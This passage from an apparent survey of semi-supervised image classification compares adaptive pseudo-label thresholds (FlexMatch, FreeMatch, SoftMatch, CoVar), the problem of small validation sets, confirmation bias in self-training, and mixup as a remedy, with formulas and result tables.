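where a larger β means greater confidence at the same distance from the boundary. The boundary itself stays at x = 0. A prediction passes a threshold of 0.95 if x is more than ln(0.95/0.05)/β = 2.94/β away from the boundary. If the class averages are −1 and 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the results are:

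| β | Predictions that pass | Wrong among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 33% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 65% | 6.4% |

All three models predict the same class for every input. The model with β = 2 is well calibrated, so fewer than 5 percent of its predictions above 0.95 are wrong. The underconfident model makes almost no use of the unlabeled data. The overconfident model's error rate above 0.95 is three times that of the calibrated model. Because entropy minimization makes a model more confident during training, a fixed threshold tends to be too strict at first and too lenient later. Wang and colleagues conclude that the threshold should start low and rise with the model's confidence.

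### Thresholds that adapt

#### FlexMatch: a threshold for each class

A single high threshold admits few images from classes that are hard to learn. Zhang and colleagues saw this with FixMatch on CIFAR-10. After 200,000 of about a million training steps, FixMatch's accuracy was 56 percent because it had learned only about half of the classes well.

Their method, FlexMatch, counts how many unlabeled images the model has confidently assigned to each class. If n(c) is the count for class c, with confidence above τ = 0.95, then

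r(c) = n(c) / (largest count of any class)

threshold for c = τ · r(c)/(2 − r(c))

Suppose the model has confidently labeled 4,000 images as ships, the most of any class, and 2,000 as cats. The threshold for ships is 0.95. For cats, r is 2,000/4,000 = 0.5 and the threshold is 0.95 × 0.5/1.5 ≈ 0.32, so training includes many more images that the model labels as cats with low confidence.

The counts are uninformative at the start, so FlexMatch divides them by the number of images without a confident prediction whenever that number is larger than the leading class's count. If 45,000 images have no confident prediction and the leading class has a count of 1,000, every threshold is about 0.01 or lower. With ten classes the top probability is always at least 0.1, so every pseudo-label enters training. A ramp-up does the opposite and keeps early guesses out, but Zhang and colleagues found that this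 warm-up reduced the error by about 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1 point on CIFAR-100. A minimum threshold of 0.5 also helped slightly, which suggests that some of the early labels were harmful.

FlexMatch was much faster than FixMatch, reaching 94 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 200,000 steps. Its final results were better mainly when labels were scarce:

| Dataset and labels | FixMatch error | FlexMatch error |
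|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 | 7.47 ± 0.28% | 4.97 ± 0.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 4.86 ± 0.05% | 4.98 ± 0.09% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 4.21 ± 0.08% | 4.19 ± 0.01% |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 46.42 ± 0.82% | 39.94 ± 1.62% |
| House numbers, 40 | 3.81 ± 1.18% | 8.19 ± 3.20% |
| House numbers, 1,000 | 1.96 ± 0.03% | 6.72 ± 0.30% |

The error of 7.47 percent for FixMatch is well below the 11 to 14 percent in the original paper. Zhang and colleagues report the lowest error among all versions of the model saved during training, which lowers the reported error for every method. But this explains little of the gap, since the median error of their last 20 saved versions is 7.99 percent. The choice of labeled images and random seeds may account for more.

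FlexMatch did worse than FixMatch, the method it was meant to improve, on the house-number dataset SVHN. Its formula treats rare classes as if they were difficult. Some digits are rarer than others in SVHN, so their counts of confident predictions never catch up with that of the most common digit, however well the model learns them. Their thresholds therefore stay low and keep letting in wrong pseudo-labels.

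#### FreeMatch: a threshold that follows the model's confidence

FreeMatch, from Wang and colleagues, needs no preset threshold. It keeps a running average of the model's confidence on unlabeled images:

τₜ = λ τₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) · (average of max q over the batch)

The average starts at 1/C for C classes, and λ, a number just below 1, sets how slowly it changes. FreeMatch also keeps a running average aₜ(c) of the probability that the model gives to each class, and lowers the threshold for classes that the model predicts less:

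threshold for c = τₜ · aₜ(c) / (largest aₜ of any class)

If the average confidence is 0.80, the highest average class probability is 0.12, for ships, and the average for cats is 0.08, then the threshold is 0.80 for ships and 0.53 for cats. According to *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026), low thresholds early in training let the model use more unlabeled data, and higher ones later suppress wrong pseudo-labels and reduce confirmation bias.

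FreeMatch helps most when there are very few labels. With 10 labels on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues measured an error of 8.07 ± 4.24 percent, compared with 13.85 ± 12.04 for FlexMatch and 24.79 ± 7.65 for FixMatch. The improvement over FlexMatch was larger on STL-10, a ten-class photo dataset whose unlabeled images also include other kinds of objects. With 40 labels on that dataset, FreeMatch's error was 15.56 percent and FlexMatch's was 29.15. With 250 labels on CIFAR-10, FreeMatch's error was 4.88 percent, almost the same as FixMatch's 4.86.

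The threshold accounts for only part of the improvement. FreeMatch also adds a loss that encourages the model to predict a variety of classes, and without this loss the error with 10 labels was 10.37 ± 7.70 percent. With 40 labels, replacing a fixed threshold with FreeMatch's reduced the error from 7.47 to 4.92 percent, even without the added loss.

Adapting the threshold again caused problems on the house numbers, where Wang and colleagues found that low early thresholds kept the model from grouping the unlabeled images properly. To fix this, they trained briefly on labeled images alone and then restricted the threshold to between 0.90 and 0.95. The error with 40 labels was then 1.97 percent, but a threshold confined to that range is almost fixed.

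#### SoftMatch: a gradual weight in place of a cutoff

With a cutoff at 0.95, a prediction of 0.951 counts fully and one of 0.949 not at all. Chen and colleagues replace the cutoff with a weight that falls gradually. Their method, SoftMatch, tracks the running mean m and variance v of the model's confidence. A prediction at or above the mean gets the full weight w_max, and one below it gets

weight = w_max · exp(−(max q − m)²/(2v))

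Suppose the mean is 0.90, the variance is 0.01 and w_max is 1:

| Confidence | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.90 or higher | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 0.60 | 0.01 |

As the model becomes more confident and its predictions vary less, the curve becomes steeper and behaves more like a threshold.

Chen and colleagues describe the choice of weights as a trade-off between quantity, the average weight of the pseudo-labels, and quality, the weighted share that is correct. They illustrate it with two interlocking crescents of points, with four labeled points in total. FixMatch left out about 71 percent of the correct pseudo-labels, while about 16 percent of the pseudo-labels FlexMatch used were wrong. SoftMatch used nearly all the points and had the lowest error. This example is easy for SoftMatch because it satisfies the cluster assumption and the less confident predictions are usually right.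 When those predictions are usually wrong, a gradual weight lets in errors that a strict cutoff would exclude.

### Is confidence the right measure?

FlexMatch, FreeMatch and SoftMatch all measure confidence in a pseudo-label by the model's highest class probability. Kim, Min and colleagues (2022) object in *ConMatch* that neural networks are often badly calibrated, so many confident predictions are wrong. One of their alternatives is to train a small additional network to estimate whether a prediction is correct. This network learns partly from labeled images, where the right answer is known. It may learn little from them when labels are few, because the main model soon fits those images and then makes few mistakes for the additional network to learn from.

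Liu, He and Liu (2026) make the related argument in *CoVar* that high confidence alone is a poor rule for selecting pseudo-labels, and that the distribution of the remaining probability also matters. For example, two predictions might both give "cat" a probability of 0.90, but the first spreads the remaining 0.10 evenly over nine classes, while the second gives it all to "dog", leaving a single strong competing class.

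Liu and colleagues measure this difference with the variance of the remaining probabilities. With K classes, top class k and an average remaining probability of a = (1 − pₖ)/(K − 1), the variance is

v = (1/(K − 1)) Σ (pⱼ − a)²

where the sum runs over every class except k. They approximate the cross-entropy between the prediction and a confident target of the same class, and obtain a score in which lower values mean a more reliable prediction:

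score = −ln pₖ + v · (K − 1)²/(2(1 − pₖ))

With ten classes, the scores of four predictions are:

| Top probability | Remaining probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | All on one rival | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | Spread evenly | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | All on one rival | 0.51 |
| 0.80 | Spread evenly | 0.22 |

By this measure, a prediction with 0.80 on the top class and the rest spread evenly over the other classes is slightly more reliable than one with 0.95 on the top class and the rest on a single other class. A confidence threshold of 0.95 would keep only the second. CoVar uses the two parts of the score as coordinates to split each batch into a more reliable and a less reliable group. It turns each prediction's position into a training weight instead of applying a cutoff to the score.

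The derivation does not show that low scores mean correct answers, because the target is the model's own top class. The better evidence comes from an experiment on image segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. Liu and colleagues trained on different groups of pixels and measured the overlap with the correct regions, where higher is better:

| Pixels used for training | Overlap |
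|---|---|
| All with confidence of at least 0.95 | 77.2% |
| Only those of them that CoVar selects | 78.9% |
| All that CoVar selects, at any confidence | 79.8% |

Dropping the confident pixels that CoVar rejects improved the result by 1.7 points, so on balance those pixels did harm. Adding the less confident pixels that it accepts gained another 0.9 points. The variance part of the score needs at least three classes. With two, only one other class remains, so the variance is always zero and selection depends only on confidence.

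Liu and colleagues also list error rates for image classification, in percent:

| Dataset and labels | FixMatch | FlexMatch | FreeMatch | SoftMatch | CoVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 | 8.27 | 5.14 | 4.90 | 5.13 | 4.81 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 5.02 | 4.96 | 4.91 | 4.91 | 4.75 |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 53.43 | 50.09 | 49.18 | 49.58 | 47.49 |
| House numbers, 250 | 2.08 | 4.95 | 4.14 | 2.09 | 2.08 |
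| STL-10, 40 | 40.74 | 22.19 | 26.52 | 22.40 | 22.12 |
| STL-10, 250 | 9.75 | 8.67 | 8.84 | 7.96 | 8.74 |

When labels are scarce, the large gains come from replacing FixMatch's fixed threshold, and the four adaptive methods differ much less from one another. With 40 labels on CIFAR-10, for example, CoVar leads FreeMatch by 0.09 points, which is less than CoVar's own spread of 0.29. SoftMatch also avoids the loss of accuracy that FlexMatch and FreeMatch show on the house-number dataset.

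Comparisons between papers need caution. FreeMatch's error on STL-10 with 40 labels is 26.52 percent in this table and 15.56 percent in Wang and colleagues' table. This 11-point gap is far larger than most differences between the adaptive methods. Different networks and rules for choosing the saved model may both contribute.

### Who chooses the settings

Researchers usually choose the weight, the threshold and the time to stop training by comparing errors on a validation set, a set of labeled examples that the model doesn't train on. Oliver and colleagues pointed out that in semi-supervised research this set is often larger than the labeled training set. The standard validation set for the house numbers has roughly 7,000 labels, and many papers used all of them to tune methods that trained on only 1,000. In a real application, those labels would go into training.

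A realistically small validation set gives a very rough estimate of the error. Oliver and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of n independent examples is likely to be from its true value:

P(|measured error − true error| < d) > 1 − 2 exp(−2nd²)

Estimating the error rate to within 1 percentage point with 95 percent certainty requires about 18,400 examples. With 100 examples, the guaranteed margin is 13.6 points. The inequality is conservative because it holds for any error rate. If the true error is near 5 percent, the usual normal approximation gives about 1,800 examples, which is still seven times the number of labels in a 250-label experiment.

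An experiment by Oliver and colleagues supports this. They took models trained on 1,000 house numbers and measured their errors on ten separate validation sets. They could tell some of the methods apart with 1,000 validation examples, but not with 100. They also tested whether the difference between two methods is easier to measure than either error, since methods may make similar mistakes on the same examples. With small validation sets, the uncertainty was still larger than the differences.

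Weight decay and momentum can affect the error more than the threshold does. *FixMatch* reports that changing weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, by a factor of ten can raise the error by 10 percentage points or more when labels are few. Increasing momentum from 0.9 to 0.99, which gives earlier training steps more influence on the current one, raised the error from 4.84 to 21.97 percent. The worst threshold in the paper's tests raised it by about 1.5 points.

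Choosing settings once and reusing them reduces the number of validation labels needed. *FixMatch* used almost the same settings on four datasets and for every number of labels, with exceptions such as a higher weight decay on CIFAR-100. This is good evidence that settings can carry over between similar datasets of small photographs, but ImageNet needed different ones.

Adaptive methods remove only some of the choices. FreeMatch needs no preset threshold, but Wang and colleagues varied the weight of its extra loss between datasets and treated the house-number dataset differently. CoVar's selection step has no threshold to tune, but the classification system around it still uses thresholds that differ by dataset. Researchers must also choose when to stop training. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, Zhang and colleagues saw FlexMatch's accuracy decline after 800,000 steps, which could be detected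 only with labeled images.

With no labels at all, settings have to come from another task or from the model's own predictions. Settings from another task work if the two tasks are alike, but this is hard to check without labels. The confidence and consistency of the model's predictions are poor guides because training already rewards them. Someone who chose FixMatch's threshold by the share of images that passed would pick 0.25 or 0.50, the two worst values in the table. The share of wrong pseudo-labels would be a much better guide, but measuring it requires labels.

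A hundred validation labels can help prevent the worst outcome, because they are enough to distinguish a model that is right 95 percent of the time from one that has fallen to 12 percent. They are too few to choose between thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95, since the margin of error of 13.6 points is far larger than the difference in their error rates.

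## How early mistakes reinforce themselves

A model trained on its own predictions tends to fit its mistakes and grow more certain of them, a problem called confirmation bias. It can persist despite a confidence threshold, because confident mistakes still pass. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) presents the thresholds of FixMatch, FlexMatch and FreeMatch as attempts to limit confirmation bias.

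### The feedback loop

Suppose that FixMatch processes an unlabeled photograph of a dog early in training:

1. The model gives "cat" a probability of 0.96 on the weakly altered copy. This exceeds the threshold of 0.95, so "cat" becomes the pseudo-label.
2. Training raises the probability of "cat" on the strongly altered copy.
3. The network uses the same weights for every image, so "cat" also becomes more probable on the weakly altered copy and on similar photographs of dogs.
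4. The first photograph now passes the threshold by a wider margin. Some of the similar ones pass for the first time, with the same wrong label.

From then on, the photograph passes the threshold every time unless training on other examples brings the model's confidence back below it. Lowering the confidence becomes harder as it grows. In a yes/no classifier, a wrong prediction made with probability 0.99 has a logit about eleven times as far from the decision boundary as one made with probability 0.6.

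Correctly labeled images can correct the prediction, but wrong pseudo-labels may outnumber them. Suppose a model has 40 true labels, four for each of ten classes, and accepts 200 pseudo-labels that are 90 percent accurate. This adds 20 wrong labels, half the number of true ones. If the mistakes are spread over all the classes, the correct labels may outweigh them. But the 200 images might include 20 dogs, all labeled "cat". Overall accuracy would still be 90 percent, but 20 of the 24 dogs in the training set would be mislabeled.

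Poor calibration makes the loop more likely to start. *Are We Overconfident in Models and Results* (2026), a paper on medical scans, points out that confidence-based methods can then select early mistakes for further training.

### Measuring the effect on CIFAR-10

In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), Arazo, Ortego and colleagues measured how much damage this can do. They trained a 13-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, or passes through the data, and set aside 5,000 images for validation. The network first trained for 10 epochs on labeled images alone. After that, they used its class probabilities for every unlabeled image as soft pseudo-labels, updating them at the end of each epoch. They didn't apply a confidence threshold.

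The loss had two further terms:

loss = cross-entropy + 0.8 · class-balance term + 0.4 · entropy term

The class-balance term penalizes a model whose average predictions favor some classes over others. The entropy term probably causes much of the increase in certainty, because training on a soft label equal to the current prediction would leave that prediction unchanged.

To track confirmation bias, Arazo and colleagues measured the model's certainty on the M images that it classified wrongly in each epoch:

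r = −(1/M) Σ (1/C) Σ ln pₖ

The inner sum runs over the C classes and the outer sum over the wrong predictions. With ten classes, r is 2.30 if each class has a probability of 0.1, 4.15 if one class has 0.91 and the others 0.01 each, and 8.29 if one class has 0.9991 and the others 0.0001 each. Computing r requires the true labels, which are available for CIFAR-10 but would not be in a real application.

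This is an imperfect measure of certainty because it depends mostly on the smallest probabilities. A model that splits its probability evenly between "cat" and "dog" and gives each of the other eight classes 0.00001 has an r of 9.35, even though it is uncertain between the two. It also does not measure how many predictions are wrong, so r has to be read together with the error rate.

With naive pseudo-labels, r rose sharply during training. The network also reached high accuracy on its training labels, most of which were its own predictions. Two remedies lowered r. Mixup, which trains on blends of images and labels, did so with both 500 and 4,000 labels. Guaranteeing at least 16 labeled images in every batch of 100 also helped with 500 labels. Validation errors, in percent, fell too:

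| Training method | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive pseudo-labels | 52.44 | 11.40 | 48.54 |
| With 16 labeled images per batch | 35.08 | 10.90 | 46.60 |
| With mixup | 32.10 | 7.16 | 41.80 |
| With both | 13.68 | 6.90 | 38.78 |

On CIFAR-10 with 500 labels, the model still misclassified about a third of the images with either remedy alone, while using both reduced the error rate by almost 39 percentage points. With 4,000 labels, there was much less error to correct.

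The number of labeled images in an ordinary batch helps explain this difference. With 500 labels, a batch of 100 contains about one labeled image and 99 pseudo-labeled ones, so training mostly pushes the network to match its own earlier predictions. With 4,000 labels, a batch already contains about nine labeled images, and raising this to 16 changes little. Too many labeled images per batch can also increase the error. With mixup and 500 labels, the error was 13.14 percent with a minimum of 8 labeled images per batch, 14.58 percent with 32, and 19.40 percent with 64.

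### Did the unlabeled images do harm?

An error of 52.44 percent shows that naive pseudo-labeling failed, but not that it was worse than ignoring the unlabeled images. That requires a comparison with a network trained on labels alone. Arazo and colleagues give test errors for such a network, along with their final method, which adds dropout and random color changes to the two remedies:

| CIFAR-10 test error | 500 labels | 1,000 labels | 4,000 labels |
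|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 43.64 ± 1.21% | 34.83 ± 1.15% | 19.26 ± 0.26% |
| Labels only, with mixup | 37.60 ± 0.65% | 28.59 ± 1.21% | 15.94 ± 0.26% |
| Mean Teacher | 27.45 ± 2.64% | 19.04 ± 0.51% | 11.41 ± 0.25% |
| Final pseudo-label method | 8.80 ± 0.45% | 6.85 ± 0.15% | 5.97 ± 0.15% |

With 500 labels, the naive method's error is 8.8 points higher than that of training on labels alone. Differences in setup could account for some of this gap, because the labels-only network also used dropout and color changes, and its error was measured on the test images instead of the validation images. With 4,000 labels, the naive method had the same disadvantages and still made far fewer errors, 11.40 percent against 19.26. It was therefore clearly useful with 4,000 labels and probably harmful with 500.

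The labels-only results also help distinguish mixup's effect on confirmation bias from its general benefits. Without pseudo-labels there is no feedback loop, yet mixup still reduced the error by 6.0 points with 500 labels and 3.3 points with 4,000. With pseudo-labels, it reduced the error by 20.3 and 4.2 points. The much larger effect with 500 labels is consistent with mixup weakening the loop, although the differences in setup limit this comparison too.

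With 250 labels, the final method also reduced the error on the house numbers from 43.60 percent, using labels alone, to 3.66 percent. With 4,000 labels, it reduced the error on Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes, from 75.69 to 56.49 percent. For the house numbers, Arazo and colleagues extended the initial training on labeled images to 150 epochs so that the first pseudo-labels would be good and training would converge reliably. On CIFAR-10, a longer initial phase made no clear difference.

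Pseudo-labels can also bring little improvement for reasons other than confirmation bias. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) tested them on cloud photographs, using a threshold of 0.95. The accepted pseudo-labels were much more reliable than the rejected predictions, but they brought only limited gains over training on the labeled images alone. The model learned little from the accepted photographs because most were visually distinctive and easy to classify, and few showed the mixed or similar-looking clouds that caused most of the errors.

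### Loss weights and network design

How far mistakes spread also depends on the weights of the entropy and class-balance terms. Arazo and colleagues varied both on CIFAR-10 while keeping mixup and the 16 labeled images per batch. With 500 labels, the validation errors in percent were:

| Class-balance weight | Entropy weight 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.94 | 29.64 | 60.76 | 83.96 |
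| 0.4 | 20.92 | 12.88 | 17.62 | 38.40 |
| 0.8 | 23.50 | 13.68 | 14.72 | 25.92 |
| 2 | 31.30 | 14.80 | 14.62 | 23.40 |

The highest error, 83.96 percent, came from combining the strongest entropy term with the weakest class-balance term. This is close to the 90 percent error of a model that gives every image the same answer. The entropy term allows a single confident answer for everything, and the class-balance term was too weak to discourage it. Moderate weights on both terms gave errors of about 13 percent.

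Weakening the entropy term too far also raised the error. With a class-balance weight of 0.8, reducing the entropy weight from 0.4 to 0.1 increased the error from 13.68 to 23.50 percent. With 4,000 labels, the weights mattered much less. Fifteen of the sixteen combinations had errors between 6.9 and 8.8 percent. The exception, again the strongest entropy term with the weakest class-balance term, had an error of 33.98 percent.

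The network itself made a large difference too. The table shows validation errors with 500 labels for the 13-layer network and two residual networks, which include connections that skip layers. All used both remedies:

| Additional changes | 13-layer | Wide ResNet-28-2 | PreAct ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.68% | 29.50% | 13.90% |
| Dropout of 0.1 | 12.62% | 14.14% | 14.78% |
| Dropout of 0.3 | 11.94% | 30.56% | 14.78% |
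| Dropout of 0.1 and color changes | 9.16% | 10.94% | 14.96% |

Arazo and colleagues attribute the 29.50 percent error to stronger confirmation bias, because this network fitted wrong pseudo-labels while failing to learn the labeled images properly. Size alone does not explain the ranking. The 13-layer network did best after the additional changes, but its 3 million weights put it between the Wide ResNet, with 1.5 million, and the PreAct ResNet, with 11 million. The table does not include the spread between runs, so some of the Wide ResNet's swings may be due to chance.

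With 250 labels, the final method had a test error of 9.37 percent on the 13-layer network, but 24.81 and 23.86 percent on the two residual networks, with spreads of about 5 points. The remedies let training work with fewer labels, but how many fewer depended on the network.

### Why early pseudo-labels matter most

Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, trained a small network with FlexMatch on two interlocking crescents of points. They measured confirmation bias by the accuracy of the pseudo-labels at the end of training. This accuracy was almost the same with 5, 10 or 20 labels per class, but much lower with 2. After about 25 of the 200 training iterations, the network corrected few of its remaining mistakes.

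Wen and colleagues then tested whether better pseudo-labels help more at some stages of training than at others. They made these by grouping the points into clusters several times and giving the points in each cluster the label of its labeled members. At the start of training, most of these labels were more accurate than the network's own predictions. The researchers added them to the network's predictions for five epochs, beginning at the start of training or after a quarter, half or three quarters of it. On average over 20 experiments, adding the labels early improved test accuracy more than adding them later.

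This fits the idea that mistakes become entrenched, but there are other possible explanations. Adding labels early leaves more time for further learning. The network's predictions are also worst at the start, so the same additional labels correct more mistakes then. Most of the mistakes present after 25 iterations, a quarter of the way through training, were still there at the end, which counts somewhat against this last explanation.

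Wen and colleagues tried the same approach on CIFAR-10 with only ten labels. Clustering raw pixels would work poorly, so they clustered features from a network that had learned from the images without any labels. Over three runs, the accuracies were:

| Choice of the ten labeled images | Without extra early pseudo-labels | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.17 ± 13.01% | 68.01 ± 15.96% |
| Selected from the clusters | 76.65 ± 5.29% | 82.95 ± 5.45% |

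The gain of almost 10 points with randomly chosen images is smaller than the spread between runs, so it is weak evidence on its own. Choosing images that represented their clusters well had a larger effect, raising accuracy by about 18 points even without the extra pseudo-labels.

With randomly chosen images, only about 52 percent of the extra pseudo-labels were correct. They may still have helped because they guided only the early part of training, when the model had little else to learn from. In the standard setup, Wen and colleagues used them for the first 7,000 of about a million steps. Keeping them until the end lowered accuracy because the model's own predictions were better by then. The extra pseudo-labels were also unnecessary with 40 labels, where FlexMatch alone reached 94.86 percent accuracy and the full method reached 94.35 percent.

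### When neighbors correct a mistake

Self-training often corrects mistakes rather than reinforcing them, as FixMatch's results on CIFAR-10 show. Wei and colleagues explain how this can happen using the same expansion condition that they applied to learning without labels. In this condition, two examples are neighbors if the allowed alterations can turn both into the same input, or nearly the same input.

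Their theorem for pseudo-labels applies to a new classifier trained on a fixed set of pseudo-labels. The loss is a weighted sum of the fraction of examples on which the classifier disagrees with the pseudo-labels and the fraction whose predicted class changes under some allowed alteration.

Suppose a class contains 100 photographs of dogs, 12 of which have the pseudo-label "cat", and any group of up to 12 photographs has a neighborhood at least 6 times its size. The 12 mislabeled photographs then have at least 72 photographs in their neighborhood. At most 12 of these are the mislabeled ones themselves, so at least 60 have the correct pseudo-label. A fully consistent classifier must give neighbors the same label. If it labeled the 12 photographs "cat", it would also have to label those 60 neighbors "cat" and disagree with their pseudo-labels. If it labeled all 100 photographs "dog", it would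 disagree with only 12 pseudo-labels. The classifier with the lowest loss therefore corrects the mistakes, even without the true labels.

The theorem also allows for classifiers that are not fully consistent. Let a be the largest mislabeled share in any class, and let μ be the share of examples whose true class some allowed alteration can change. The theorem requires a to be below 1/3, and groups making up at most a share a of their class to expand by a factor of more than 3. If c is the smaller of 1/a and this expansion factor, then

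error ≤ 2/(c − 1) · error of the pseudo-labels + 2c/(c − 1) · μ

In the dog example, c is 6. If every class has 12 percent wrong pseudo-labels and μ is 0.1 percent, the new classifier's error is at most 0.4 × 12 + 2.4 × 0.1 = 5.04 percent.

The initial error has a large effect on the guarantee. The next table shows the best case, with μ at zero, the same share of mistakes in every class and an expansion factor of at least 1/a:

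| Wrong pseudo-labels | c | Highest possible error after training |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 | 25.7% |
| 20% | 5 | 10.0% |
| 10% | 10 | 2.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 0.5% |

Reducing the mistakes from 20 to 10 percent lowers the error bound by more than three quarters. At c = 3, the first factor in the formula is 1, so the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement.

Correction can fail if the mistakes are isolated from correct labels. Suppose all photographs of one breed of dog have the pseudo-label "cat", and no allowed alteration makes them resemble other breeds. Their neighborhood then contains only mislabeled dogs. A classifier can mislabel the whole group while matching every pseudo-label and predicting consistently across alterations. A low average error does not rule this out, which is why the theorem depends on the worst class and on every small group within it.

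The theorem gives sufficient conditions for correction, so a model that fails to meet them may still correct its mistakes. On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, the labels-only model had an error of 39.12 percent, so it misclassified more than a third of the images in at least one class. The theorem does not cover a model that starts there, yet FixMatch still improved greatly. Its threshold, which the theorem does not include, probably helped by excluding many early mistakes. The naive method of Arazo and colleagues had neither a threshold nor a consistency loss, so it had less to stop mistakes from spreading.

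### When repeated self-training finds the right boundary

The expansion theorem covers a single round of training on fixed pseudo-labels. Most of the available theory on repeated rounds concerns linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary.

Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*, studied two equally common classes whose examples form round clusters. They proved that if the first classifier's error is below a certain constant, which doesn't depend on the number of input dimensions, self-training on enough unlabeled examples brings the error as close as desired to the lowest possible. The procedure uses hard pseudo-labels and rescales the weights to a fixed length after every step, so that the classifier cannot lower its loss by making them larger.

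Frei and colleagues' limit on the initial classifier's error is very conservative. For normally distributed clusters and the usual logistic loss, their formula requires that error to be at most about 0.08 percent. The result therefore proves that a good enough start leads to correction, but gives little indication of how good the start has to be in practice.

The features the first classifier relies on can matter as much as its accuracy. Frei and colleagues describe a 2020 result by Yining Chen and others for data in which some features are unrelated to the true class. Self-training learns to ignore these features if the first classifier does not depend on them much. If it depends on them heavily, its pseudo-labels repeat the false connection between these features and the class, and the result no longer holds.

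Takahashi's analysis, revised in 2026, follows the direction of the boundary from round to round. The classifier computes a logit from the weighted inputs plus a constant:

logit = w · x + b

The best direction for the weight vector w is along the line between the two cluster centers. Let M be the squared cosine of the angle between w and this line, so that M is 1 when the direction is perfect and 0 when it carries no information. With soft labels and a small penalty on large weights, M changes as

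dM/dt = C · M · (1 − M)

Here t is the number of rounds multiplied by the strength of the penalty. Takahashi assumes that each round adds some information in the right direction, which makes C positive. M then stays at 0 if it starts there and approaches 1 from any other starting point. For the squared-error loss, C is a constant and the solution is

M(t) = 1/(1 + (1/M₀ − 1) · e^(−Ct))

If M starts at 0.1, it reaches 0.5 at Ct = 2.2 and 0.9 at Ct = 4.4. A poor start therefore delays the correction but doesn't prevent it. Many small updates work well because the random error in each update is proportional to the square of the penalty's strength, so weakening the penalty reduces the error faster than it reduces the useful information.

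The squared cosine does not show which way w points. In the squared-error solution, the direction never reverses. A classifier that starts out worse than chance therefore finds the right boundary but keeps the two classes swapped.

Takahashi's analysis contains other ways to fail:

- Without any penalty on the weights, a classifier trained on its own soft labels can simply reproduce itself. Every mistake then remains exactly as it was.
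- If each round has too few unlabeled examples compared with the number of input dimensions, performance becomes extremely poor.
- If one class is more common, the penalty shrinks w but not the constant b. As b comes to dominate the logit, the classifier can end up giving the same answer to almost every input, even though the direction of w keeps improving.

The last problem can occur even when the classes are only slightly imbalanced. With 49.5 percent of the examples in one class and 50.5 percent in the other, ordinary self-training still did not fully match the performance of training on true labels.

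In both linear analyses, the classifier gets new unlabeled examples at every step, so it never trains on the same wrong pseudo-label twice. This removes one of the main ways mistakes can become entrenched. In the experiments by Arazo and colleagues, the network trained on the same photographs in all 400 epochs and could memorize individual wrong labels. Takahashi notes that reusing the same examples may require further measures, such as stopping training early.

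## Remedies: blended examples, guaranteed labels and matched class proportions

Mixup and a minimum number of labeled images per batch both reduced confirmation bias on CIFAR-10. Mixup makes the training targets less extreme, and the added labeled images give true labels more influence. Distribution alignment rescales predictions to control how often the model predicts each class, which the first two methods don't do. Debiased Self-Training stops pseudo-labels from training the layer that produces them.

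### Mixup

Mixup trains on weighted blends of two inputs and of their labels. For inputs x₁ and x₂ with labels y₁ and y₂, the blend is

x = δ x₁ + (1 − δ) x₂

y = δ y₁ + (1 − δ) y₂

The weight δ is a random number between 0 and 1 that follows a beta distribution with both parameters equal to α. At α = 1 all values are equally likely, and a larger α makes near-equal blends more common.

Suppose a model gives an unlabeled photograph of a dog the soft pseudo-label (0.97, 0.03) for "cat" and "dog". Mixup pairs it with a labeled photograph of a dog, and δ is 0.6. Each pixel of the blend is 60 percent from the first photograph and 40 percent from the second, and the label is

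0.6 × (0.97, 0.03) + 0.4 × (0, 1) = (0.58, 0.42)

Cross-entropy with a soft label is lowest when the prediction equals the label. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.97 on the blend, where the label for "cat" is 0.58, the gradient on the "cat" logit is 0.97 − 0.58 = 0.39, and training pushes that logit down. On the original photograph, the pseudo-label would equal the prediction, so the gradient would be zero.

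Blended labels restrain overconfidence because the target for a blend of two classes is never 1 for either class, so near-certain predictions increase the loss. Blending also trains the model to change its prediction gradually between the two images. *mixup* (2017) argues that this nearly linear behavior reduces erratic predictions away from the training examples. Arazo and colleagues blend images for training but compute pseudo-labels in a separate pass on the original images, with dropout and augmentation off to keep the labels as accurate as possible.

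Stronger blending helped up to a point. With 500 labels on CIFAR-10, raising α from 0.1 to 1 cut the validation error from 23.18 to 13.68 percent, and raising α to 4 cut the error to 10.60 percent. After Arazo and colleagues added dropout and color changes, the choice between 1 and 4 no longer mattered.

Mixup assumes that a 60/40 blend of two images should have a 60/40 label. This assumption can fail if a blend of two examples from one class looks like an example of another. *GenLabel* (2022) gives a three-point example where including one such pair moves the classifier's fitted parameter from 1/2 to 7/16. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs a dataset on which mixup fails to fit the training examples, but also proves that this cannot happen under mild conditions.

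Mixup can also make a classifier less confident than the data justify. In an example from *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026), the label is "yes" for a quarter of the cases at one input and three quarters at another. A logistic classifier trained normally matches both frequencies, while one trained with mixup has a flatter curve. If the two inputs are equally common, the higher probability falls only slightly, from 0.750 to about 0.748.

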